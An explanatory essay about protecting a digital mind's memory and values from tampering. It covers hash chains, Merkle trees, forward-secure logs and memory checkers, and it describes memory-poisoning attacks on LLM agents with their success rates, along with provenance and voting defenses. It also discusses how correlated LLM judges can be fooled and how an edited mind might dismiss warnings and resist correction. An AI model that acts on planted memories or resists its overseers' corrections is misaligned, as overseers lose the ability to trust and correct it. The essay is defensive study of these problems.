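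Now suppose that on the evening of 5 March the mind read the last hash, d925, to the second trustee over the phone. The attacker would then have to find a different diary that produces the same final hash, which is infeasible. The trustee's copy of the hash is a commitment, a value deposited in advance that fixes a record without revealing it, so she doesn't have to store or see the diary. If someone could guess the contents and test each guess against the hash, the mind should add a long random number before hashing.

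A mismatch with the trustee's hash shows that something in the diary has changed, but not what. If the trustee has a hash for every evening, the mind can check each day separately, starting from the hash for the evening before. This identifies the altered days, but a hash can't restore the original text.

A chain is a slow way to check one old record against the latest hash, because the checker has to read every record that follows. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, is much faster. For four records:

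1. Hash each record to get a, b, c and d.
2. Hash these in pairs to get ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. Hash the results to get the root, H(ab, cd), and deposit the root outside.

To prove that record 2 belongs to the diary, the mind gives the trustee the record and the hashes a and cd. She hashes the record to get b, combines it with a to get ab, combines that with cd, and compares the result with her root. The proof contains two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the diary adds one more. For 2²⁰ records, or about a million, it contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

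### Keys that an intruder can't run backward

Anyone who can write to the diary can also add to the chain, so the mind may want to mark its own records with a secret key. It can use a private key to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Or it can use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag made and checked with the same secret key.

If the mind keeps the key in its own state, an intruder who copies that state can sign a false record and backdate it. A valid signature then shows only that someone with the key signed the record. The theft also casts doubt on the mind's genuine records, because the intruder could have produced those too.

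In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a security goal for this situation, which is that someone who steals today's key should not be able to forge yesterday's records. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a practical design. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The mind shares a secret starting key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere.
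2. When the mind writes record j, it adds the record to the hash chain and calculates a tag from the newest hash: tag(j) = MAC(A(j), h(j)).
3. It calculates the next key from the current one: A(j+1) = H(A(j)).
4. It permanently erases A(j).

An intruder who breaks in after record 100 finds only A(101). They can calculate every later key from it, but getting A(100) would mean running the hash function backward. They therefore can't produce correct tags for altered versions of records 1 to 100. The trusted machine can detect such changes because it has A(0) and can recalculate every key. The full design also encrypts the records, so the intruder can't read the old ones either.

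Schneier and Kelsey point out that records written after the break-in are not protected, because the machine will write whatever the intruder wants. An intruder who arrives after the mind tags record 100 but before it erases A(100) can change that record too.

A digital mind's operators probably make backups, which makes erasing a key harder. If Friday's backup contains Friday's key, anyone who steals the backup can derive every later key and forge any record made since Friday. The backup must therefore leave the key out, and a mind restored from it will need a new one.

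Under this design, the mind also can't verify its own old tags, because it has erased the keys that made them. It must ask the trusted machine, which knows A(0) and so could forge any record. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public keys to let a verifier check a log without being able to forge it. The mind could then check its own diary, but only with a genuine copy of the public key. If that copy is stored in the mind's state, an intruder can replace the diary and the key together.

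### Missing endings and restored pasts

Suppose records 96 to 100 describe strange login attempts, and the intruder gets in just after record 100. The intruder can't rewrite those records but can delete them, leaving a diary that ends with record 95, which has a valid tag. Since A(96) no longer exists, nobody can write a valid replacement for record 96, so the diary must either stop at 95 or skip to 101.

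Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptography can't prevent deletion. It can only guarantee that the trusted machine will detect a deletion if the mind eventually contacts that machine. Preventing deletion takes something like a paper printout or a disk that can't be overwritten. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* lists detecting a shortened log as a requirement for any secure design.

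If a diary stops abruptly, an intruder may have cut it short or the computer may have crashed. The mind can reduce this ambiguity by writing a record every hour, even if nothing has happened. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the mind permanently closes a diary by writing a tagged final record and erasing the last key, so an intruder who arrives later can't cut the diary short and add a convincing ending. But no design can reveal an event that the mind never recorded. If an intruder stops the mind from writing down a phone call, the diary will be incomplete even if every record in it is genuine.

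Restoring an old backup of the mind is harder to detect than deleting records. If an attacker restores a backup from Monday night, it includes Monday's key, so every hash and tag in it is correct, and the mind goes on writing valid records from there.

The trustee can detect the change if she has a hash from Tuesday, because Monday's diary doesn't contain the records that produced it. A counter outside the mind that only goes up would also work, much like the trustworthy watch that let Orseau and Ring's agent reject a memory of the wrong length. But if the trustee receives a hash only on Sundays, she won't notice when someone restores Monday's backup on Wednesday.

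An intruder can therefore rewrite less of the record if the mind contacts the outside more often. If the mind uses an ordinary hash chain and deposits a hash outside itself every 24 hours, an intruder who arrives at a random time can rewrite the last 12 hours on average. With hourly deposits, this falls to 30 minutes. If the mind also replaces its keys after each record, the intruder can delete the records from that period but can't rewrite them. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer should set the frequency of contact according to how often break-ins are likely.

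### Proving when a record existed

An attacker can write a record on 10 March and date it 3 March. Trusted timestamping can expose this. The mind sends each record's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the record. The attacker can't get a timestamp earlier than 10 March, so a mind that always has its records stamped the day they are written should distrust the backdated one.

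The timestamping service might be dishonest, or someone might steal its key. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed that the service link the hashes from all its customers in a chain. To insert a backdated record, the service would then have to change values that other customers already held.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest a similar scheme for machines that keep logs. Each machine regularly sends its latest hash to others, which write it into their own logs. If 30 charities each had a copy of the mind, anyone who rewrote one diary would, to hide the change, also have to rewrite every diary that contained its hashes. Schneier and Kelsey say this can make changing old entries impractical even when an attacker controls some of the machines. It would help less if all 30 minds ran the same software and the attacker got into them all the same way.

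A timestamp gives the latest date on which someone could have created a record, but not the earliest. An attacker could write a false record in February and have it stamped on 3 March. To show that a record isn't older than its date, the mind can include something that nobody knew in advance, such as that day's closing share prices. Together, the timestamp and the prices limit when someone could have written the record, but they don't show whether it is true.

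### A small trusted store and a large untrusted memory

Old diary records should never change, but other memories need updating. If the second trustee gets a new phone number, the mind must replace the old one. An attacker can then restore the old number, whose signature is still valid, and the mind will call whoever has that number now.

In *Checking the correctness of memories*, Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991) studied this problem as an extension of program checking, in which a small trusted routine tests the answers of a large program. A memory checker uses a small reliable memory to check a large one that an adversary controls. Whenever the user asks for a value, the checker must return the one most recently stored or report a fault.

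A Merkle tree can do this with only its root in the reliable memory. To look up the phone number among a million records, the checker fetches it along with 20 hashes, recalculates the root and compares the result with the stored root. To change the number, it first checks the old one the same way, then recalculates the hashes above it and stores the new root. The old number will no longer pass, because it belongs to a tree with a different root. If each record is 1,000 bytes, a 32-byte root can protect about a gigabyte.

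Researchers have worked out how cheap such checks can be. Write n for the size of the large memory in bits, p for the size of the trusted store, and q for the number of times the checker must consult the large memory for each request. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, describe two methods from Blum and colleagues:

- With cryptography, the trusted store needs to be only about as large as a key, and q grows in proportion to log n.
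- Without cryptography, q is roughly n/p, but the check works even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

Ignoring constant factors, a memory of a million bits with a trusted store of 1,000 bits needs about 20 consultations per request with cryptography and 1,000 without. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum later proved that beating the n/p trade-off requires one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. *Quantum Online Memory Checking* (van Dam and Yuan, 2010) showed that a quantum checker can beat the n/p trade-off with very little private memory.

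Boyle and colleagues proved a limit that applies even with cryptography:

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

O(q) means some constant multiple of q. If the trusted store is much smaller than the large memory, q must therefore grow at least in proportion to log n / log log n. Earlier work had shown this only for checkers that always consult the same locations for a given request. The new proof covers every design, including those that choose locations at random or in response to what they find. Boyle and colleagues also give a design that matches the limit up to a constant factor, and they show that if every lookup accesses very few locations, changes must access very many.

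These limits apply only to checkers that must catch an error immediately. A checker that only has to report whether an error occurred somewhere in a batch of requests can do a constant average amount of work per request, without any cryptographic assumptions. The charity's mind could run this kind of check every night, but it might pay the invoice before the check detects any tampering.

All of these designs need the trusted store. Without it, an attacker could restore the entire memory to an earlier state, and the checker could not detect the rollback. The trusted part also includes the routine that compares the roots and the machine that runs it.

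### False records with valid signatures

AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, now often keep notes from earlier sessions, much like the mind's diary. They retrieve the notes that seem relevant to a new request. In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets a false or malicious note into the agent's memory to influence a later task.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites several successful attacks. One, carried out through ordinary conversation with the agent, reportedly worked 76% to 99% of the time. Another succeeded 62% of the time with a single false record in a store of 23,000. In a third, 10 false records in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved.

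These rates may not predict how often real attacks would succeed. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks often require direct access to the memory or the user's password. It adds that another attack, which uses malicious web pages, works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates would prevent. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving more information makes agents better at long tasks and also gives attackers more opportunities, so the risk is hard to avoid altogether.

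Sharma tested whether cryptographic tags would help protect an assistant from false memories. The assistant, which worked for a fictional company, had ten genuine memories about company policy, and attackers added false ones on 15 topics, such as how much an employee could spend without approval. Without protection, the attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. With a filter that looked for suspicious wording, they still succeeded 87% to 100% of the time.

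Sharma then had a server tag every record that arrived through the normal route, using a key the attackers didn't have. The assistant ignored anything without a valid tag, and attacks that wrote directly to the database never succeeded. Each result comes from only 15 trials, so the trials alone can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 18%. The better evidence is that an attacker without the key would have to guess a 256-bit tag.

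The tags did nothing against an attacker who was a legitimate user. This attacker gave the assistant a false policy through the normal route, the server tagged it like any other record, and the attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time.

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) found the same weakness with signatures. They tested a memory in which every writer signs its own records and a Merkle tree protects the collection. The signatures blocked false records from a writer the system didn't recognize, but failed when the agent accepted a false record and signed it. The signatures also failed when the agent summarized an untrusted document and signed the summary. The agent's signature was genuine, but the summary no longer showed where its contents had come from.

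Ouyang and Hou scripted these tests so that every attack either always succeeded or always failed. The results therefore show which attacks a defense can stop in principle, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. In a smaller test with a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent acted on the planted summary in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none of 20 with the full MemLineage system.

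The Berkman Klein Center's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) summarizes an essay in which Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer call for integrity in an agent's inputs, processing, storage and context. Signatures mainly protect storage, so an attacker can corrupt the inputs instead. Suppose the charity's mind initially assigns a 50% probability to tampering, and that 60% of attackers edit stored records while 40% get the mind to sign false ones. If the signature check catches every edit and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of tampering only to about 29%, and a stronger signature wouldn't lower it further.

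### Keeping track of where a memory came from

MemLineage tries to close this gap by also recording which older records the agent was reading when it wrote a new one. Each link has a weight, w, between 0 and 1, that estimates how much the old record influenced the new one. If larger numbers mean less trustworthy, the trust level of a new record c is:

trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among sources p with w(p, c) > τ

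The threshold τ determines which sources count. A summary of an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted too, even though the agent wrote and signed it. The agent can still read and discuss the summary, but the system blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that depend on it.

This works only if the estimates of influence are good. Ouyang and Hou simulated an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own summaries. The untrusted source has a weight of 0.9 in the first summary, and each later step multiplies the weight by 0.7, so by the fifth summary it is about 0.22. If the threshold τ is 0.3, the system no longer counts that source, and it trusts a record by default when no source is above the threshold. An attacker might therefore try to make a source's influence look small. The system can avoid estimating influence by counting everything the agent was reading as a source, but then it will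 distrust many harmless records.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes a stricter rule. Its system labels each record by the channel it came through, and anything the agent derives from an untrusted record stays untrusted, no matter how often the agent rewrites it. An untrusted record can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted sources support the payment or the user approves that exact payment. In the paper's tests on eight models, attacks that disguised a record's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defenses and never against this one.

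The paper also checks the rule formally with a program that examines all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. It argues that the result extends to larger systems, but a computer has not fully checked that proof. The rule depends on the labels being right. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the system will label the attacker's records as trusted, which is why the rule requires two sources.

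Sharma's second defense doesn't try to work out which records are false. The assistant retrieves 20 records, answers the question using 5 of them chosen at random, and repeats this until it has five answers. A judge, which is also a language model, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If one of the 20 records is false, it has a ¼ chance of being in each sample. The chance that it is in at least three of the five is:

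10 · (¼)³ · (¾)² + 5 · (¼)⁴ · (¾) + (¼)⁵ ≈ 10.4%

So a single false record can win the vote at most about 10.4% of the time, and in Sharma's tests it won 8.0% of the time. With three false records, the limit rises to 68%. A-MemGuard, the defense that compares conclusions from related memories, did about as well in the same test (the attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time), but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

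Random sampling reduces the influence of false records but does not identify them. It is also unclear how well the vote would work outside the experiment, where nobody has specified the right answer or the attacker's answer in advance. If the charity's mind had a judge that could reliably recognize a malicious answer, it would already have solved much of its problem.

### A correct check that the mind misreads

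All these defenses protect an agent's memory but assume that its other parts are sound. Ouyang and Hou, for example, assume that the attacker can't change the model's weights, the program that verifies signatures, the private keys or the list of public keys. If an attacker has changed the payment rule, the charity's mind could verify the whole diary, correctly find that only one trustee approved the invoice, and pay it anyway.

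The mind can also misread a failed check. The trusted machine might report that record 2 has the wrong hash, and the mind might dismiss this as a disk fault, which would often be right. A mismatch proves that the data has changed, but not that an attacker changed it. Sharma notes that replacing the secret key makes every earlier record fail the check. Two programs can also store the same record as different bytes, so Ouyang and Hou require a single standard format.

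Disk faults and format errors are probably much more common than attacks, so an untampered mind needs a way to investigate a failed check before it accuses anyone. But a tampered mind can dismiss every warning with the same innocent explanations, as some patients with anosognosia do. So the trusted machine would do better to send its result to someone who can stop the payment than to rely on the mind to act on it.

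## Outside anchors arranged in advance for values and decisions

A hash can show that the charity mind's file of values hasn't changed since last month, but it can't show whether an attacker has altered the process that turns the file into decisions. Detecting that change requires someone outside the mind who knows how it used to decide. The mind can provide that knowledge before any attack by answering a large set of questions and leaving the answers with someone else.

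### A sealed baseline

Suppose the mind writes 6,000 short cases before anyone has tampered with it. In one of them, an invoice for £5,000 is due today, one trustee has approved it and the other is on holiday, and the mind must decide whether to pay. The arrangement then has four steps:

1. The mind decides every case and gives the cases and its answers to the second trustee.
2. It deposits a timestamped hash of each case and answer with another organization, to protect the trustee's copy.
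3. It erases its own copy.
4. On days that she picks by throwing dice, the trustee draws some cases at random, puts them to the mind and compares its new answers with the old ones.

If the mind kept its own copy, an attacker could train the edited mind to repeat the old answers. The trustee should also use each case only once, because an attacker who still has access will see which ones she used. She has enough for 100 checks of 60 cases each. After that, the mind has to write new cases, and if somebody has edited it by then, the new baseline will record the attacker's values.

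The test cases should look like ordinary invoices and reach the mind by the ordinary route. Otherwise an attacker could leave the mind's answers unchanged on anything that looks like a test and change only what it does with real money. The trustee could make her test invoices payable to an account she controls, so a wrong decision costs the charity nothing.

### How many questions it takes

If the mind's answers never change without tampering, a single changed answer reveals an edit. As in the search for contradictory memories, if an edit changes a share s of the answers and the trustee asks about n cases, her chance of finding at least one change is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 60 cases, she has about a 95% chance of detecting an edit that changes 5% of answers, but only about a 45% chance of detecting one that changes 1%. She would need about 300 cases to raise the latter chance to 95%.

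She can do better by guessing what an attacker would want. Suppose 200 of the 6,000 cases concern approving payments, and the attacker's edit changes the answers to 60 of those and nothing else. That is 1% of all answers, so 60 cases drawn from the whole set will probably miss it. Ten drawn from the payment cases will catch it about 97% of the time. If the attacker wanted something else, such as the donors' addresses, she would find nothing in those ten cases.

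### Ordinary changes of mind

Real minds do change their answers. Suppose that after a year of experience, the charity's mind would answer 5% of the cases differently even if nobody had tampered with it, and that an attacker's edit changes another 5%. The trustee now has to tolerate some changes, and the tolerance determines what she can detect:

| Cases asked | Changed answers needed for an alarm | Alarm without tampering | Alarm after the edit |
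|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 95% | more than 99% |
| 60 | 8 | 1% | 25% |
| 600 | 44 | 1% | 99% |

With 60 cases and a tolerance that limits false alarms to 1%, the detection rate falls from 95% to 25%. If the probability of tampering starts at 50%, passing this test lowers it only to about 43%. Using 600 cases restores the detection rate but uses up the baseline ten times as fast. The larger test also depends on knowing how often the mind's answers normally change. If they changed 7% of the time instead of the assumed 5%, it would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time.

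An attacker who knows the tolerance can make a smaller edit. An edit that changes only 1% of answers would escape the 600-case test about nine times in ten, and 1% may be enough to get the false invoice paid. A patient attacker could also make a series of small edits. If the trustee replaced the old answers with the latest ones after each check, the next check would measure only the changes made since then. If she kept the original answers, each check would measure the combined effect of all the edits, but it would also include the mind's honest changes.

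The mind can make its baseline steadier by keeping only the cases it answers the same way across several wordings, as Wang and colleagues did with their questions of taste. It could also tell the trustee whenever it changes its mind, and why, and let the change take effect a month later. Changes it hadn't reported would then be more suspicious. An edited mind might report the attacker's rule as its own change of mind, but the trustee would have a month to ask about it.

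### Choosing the judges

The trustee can count changed answers, but somebody must also judge whether a change is an improvement or a sign of tampering. People can ask unplanned questions, and the trustee knows the charity, but people are slow, and an attacker can deceive, persuade or bribe them. A bank or other institution can apply a fixed rule for decades after the people who agreed to it have left, but it can also change its rules or come under the control of the person the mind wanted protection from.

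A stored copy of the mind from before the attack is the best authority on what the mind used to value, though it doesn't know what has happened since. Minds with a different design are less likely to share the original's weaknesses. As with independent compilers, the aim is to use a judge that the attacker hasn't prepared for. However, two honest minds can disagree about a decision as ordinary as whether to approve an invoice, so disagreement alone doesn't prove tampering.

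Using several judges makes the attacker's job harder. Suppose the mind appoints five and goes by the majority, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one. If these are independent, the chance of compromising at least three is:

10 · (0.1)³ · (0.9)² + 5 · (0.1)⁴ · (0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five judges share a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and that they are otherwise independent. Each judge's overall chance of being compromised is still 10%, but the chance of losing the majority rises to about 5.1%. Adding more judges with the same flaw can't bring that chance below 5%.

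Five copies of the charity's mind are close to the worst case for a majority vote. An email that persuades one copy that the second trustee has approved the payment will probably persuade the others, and a break-in that works on one will work on any other that runs the same software. An attacker with a 10% chance of succeeding against one copy may have nearly a 10% chance against a majority. If somebody made the copies after the edit, all five will approve of it.

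Different minds may also be less independent than they look. Researchers have measured this in language models that act as judges, grading or labeling other text. If k judges make errors whose average correlation is ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

k / [1 + (k − 1) · ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about two independent judges.

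*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges from leading developers, even when different companies had made them. So a panel of the five best models on the market might be less independent than a more varied panel.

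A different design doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of automated judge tend to make the same errors. Its data can't show whether the cause is similar training, overly literal reading or something else.

Shared errors are especially harmful when the judge resembles the mind it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. In the paper's tests, judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company or family.

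All these studies measured honest mistakes. An attacker would still have to get into each of the five minds to edit them all, but could deceive the judges with an argument or a forged document that exploits a mistake they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before relying on it. The charity's mind could likewise test its panel on old invoices, including some known frauds, to see which judges fail together.

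### What redundancy can preserve

Copies are much better protection against accidents. If each of three copies of the values file has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault at a particular place, the majority will be wrong there only about 3 times in 100 million. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that advanced AI could let an institution preserve its values for millions of years. Redundant storage and error correction would keep the original information intact, and the institution could consult preserved minds about later decisions.

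Restoring the values of the charity's mind would be simplest if they were in a file separate from the rest of its thinking, because someone could replace that file without erasing what the mind had learned. In a language model, values and knowledge are mixed in the same weights, so restoring the old weights would also erase what the model had learned since. Error correction can't distinguish the good changes from the bad ones. A preserved copy can help judge them, because the trustee can start it up, show it the disputed invoice and compare its decision with the present mind's.

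Error correction relies on faults being independent, but an attacker who can write to all three copies can make the same change in each. Error correction will then preserve the attacker's version. Different people should therefore hold the copies, and at least one copy should be kept where nobody can overwrite it.

### When the verdict comes back to the mind

Suppose the judges tell the mind that somebody has edited its payment rule. The mind might understand the message and still reply that requiring only one approval is a better rule, or that the trustee has always been too cautious. If the judges detect 95% of edits but an edited mind accepts their verdict only 30% of the time, the arrangement corrects 28.5% of edits. Even perfect judges would raise this only to 30%.

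An anchor that can act avoids the problem. If the bank refuses any payment over £1,000 without the second trustee's signature, the money is safe whatever the mind believes. This requires trusting the bank and the trustee, but not the mind.

This power also makes the judges a more valuable target, because an attacker who takes over a judge that can freeze payments can stop the charity's work at once, without having to persuade the mind as they would through a judge that can only give advice. If any one of the five judges could order a freeze, an attacker with an independent 10% chance of compromising each would be able to order one about 41% of the time. Requiring three judges reduces this to 0.9%, but it also lets an attacker who has compromised three of them prevent a justified freeze. Even with no attacker, weekly checks with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly freeze payments about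 once every two years.

The danger depends on what the anchor is allowed to do. A bank that can hold a payment for two days can cause a delay, which the charity can recover from. A judge who can overwrite the mind's values could install any rule and call it a repair. It therefore seems best to give an anchor the narrowest power that prevents the harm, and to reserve changes to the mind itself for a larger group of judges who take more time.

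Restoring the mind's old values against its present wishes would look like tampering, except that the mind authorized it in advance. People who expect to lose their judgment or their ideals also face the question of whether such earlier permission still counts.

### Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who uses his wife as an anchor for his values. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask, and says he releases her from the promise.

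Most people think the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception when the recipient's judgment is clouded. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend is not released, because addiction is affecting the smoker's judgment. Without such a reason, telling someone to ignore later instructions has no special force. In Parfit's example, a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders them to forget this and retreat, they should retreat.

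The Russian's judgment is sound in middle age, so his wife needs another reason to refuse him. Parfit thinks a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. If these connections have weakened enough, she may think of her husband as a later self who has replaced the young man she married. She made her promise to the young man, so only he can release her from it.

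Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that this reasoning defeats the original plan. If one self can't bind another by a promise, the young man had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. Beck also points out that about twenty years have passed for the wife too. If her husband has become a new self, she probably has as well, and is no longer bound by her younger self's promise. If enough of both younger selves remains for her promise to bind her, her husband may also keep some right to release her from it.

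These objections are weaker against an arrangement to detect tampering. The charity's mind can ask its anchors to resist edits by an attacker without asking them to resist everything it might later learn. Like the smoker's friend, they would have a reason, independent of any theory of personal identity, to doubt the later request. But they would need evidence of an attack, because changed answers alone can't show whether the mind's values were edited or its ideals faded. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) contains an earlier version of the story, in which the husband asks his wife to see the older man only as his "later self" and doesn't use the word "corrupted". An anchor often has to choose between these two descriptions without knowing which is right.

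Beck's point about the wife applies to any human anchor. In twenty years the second trustee may have retired, forgotten why the rule mattered or come to prefer the attacker's version. The mind should therefore write down its reasons as well as its answers, and check its anchors from time to time while it can still replace them.

### Self-binding directives

Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement with their doctors, called a self-binding directive. In this document, they consent while well to compulsory treatment during a later episode, even if they refuse it at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it was written for.

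*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea and 10% did not. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favor, and 89% of those in favor wrote that illness distorted their thinking. Fewer than 6% of the people contacted completed the survey, and those interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to do so. The results show that many patients want such directives, but do not give a reliable estimate of the proportion.

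Some respondents rejected the idea that their thinking when ill was invalid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Others worried that a directive would go out of date. Another asked how anyone could know that the writer had been of sound mind, or that no one had befriended them for money. The charity's mind has the same problem. If an attacker tampers with it before it deposits its baseline, its anchors will protect the attacker's values.

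The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also objects more broadly. It wants to abolish involuntary treatment and rejects assessments of mental capacity as discriminatory, although it supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients want others to overrule them when they are severely ill, and that refusing them this option also limits their autonomy.

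Laws in different countries provide examples of anchors that trigger action and anchors that mainly provide information. The Netherlands has recognized self-binding directives since 2008 and revised its rules in 2020. Yet *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people complete one and that doctors rarely use one to give compulsory care. Many professionals know little about them, and getting legal permission to act on one is slow and complicated. An anchor that takes weeks of paperwork to activate would be little use for an urgent decision, such as whether to pay an invoice due today.

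Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient valued being able to get treatment early because, without a directive, they never became dangerous enough to qualify for compulsory admission. Interviewees also said a directive could make compulsion unnecessary by reminding people what they had wanted when they were well. The researchers found the patients through their clinicians, so people with bad experiences may be missing. Critics outside the study fear that doctors will intervene too early, that relatives will influence what people write, and that the directives leave no room for a genuine change of mind.

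In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 defines an advance choice document, under the heading *Help and information for patients*, as a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about future mental health care, made while they have the capacity to make it. Clinicians must consider the document but aren't legally required to follow it, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). The government will introduce the Act's changes over eight to ten years, according to NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026).

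Documents that leave the final decision to others may still make a difference. Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care*, cite systematic reviews in which such documents reduced detentions by up to 25%. But these documents inform doctors, whose judgment is intact, as well as the patient. A report that goes only to an edited mind has no reader with intact judgment.

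Swiss law is between these two positions. Doctors there must follow an advance directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, as *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains. The exception for current wishes protects people who have changed their minds, but it could also cancel the directive just when it is needed if an attacker has edited those wishes.

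Many of Gergel's respondents with bipolar disorder had recovered from severe episodes, so they could compare how they thought in each state and revise their instructions for the next time. An edited mind, such as the charity's, may never recover by itself, so a copy from before the edit would have to judge whether its anchors did the right thing.
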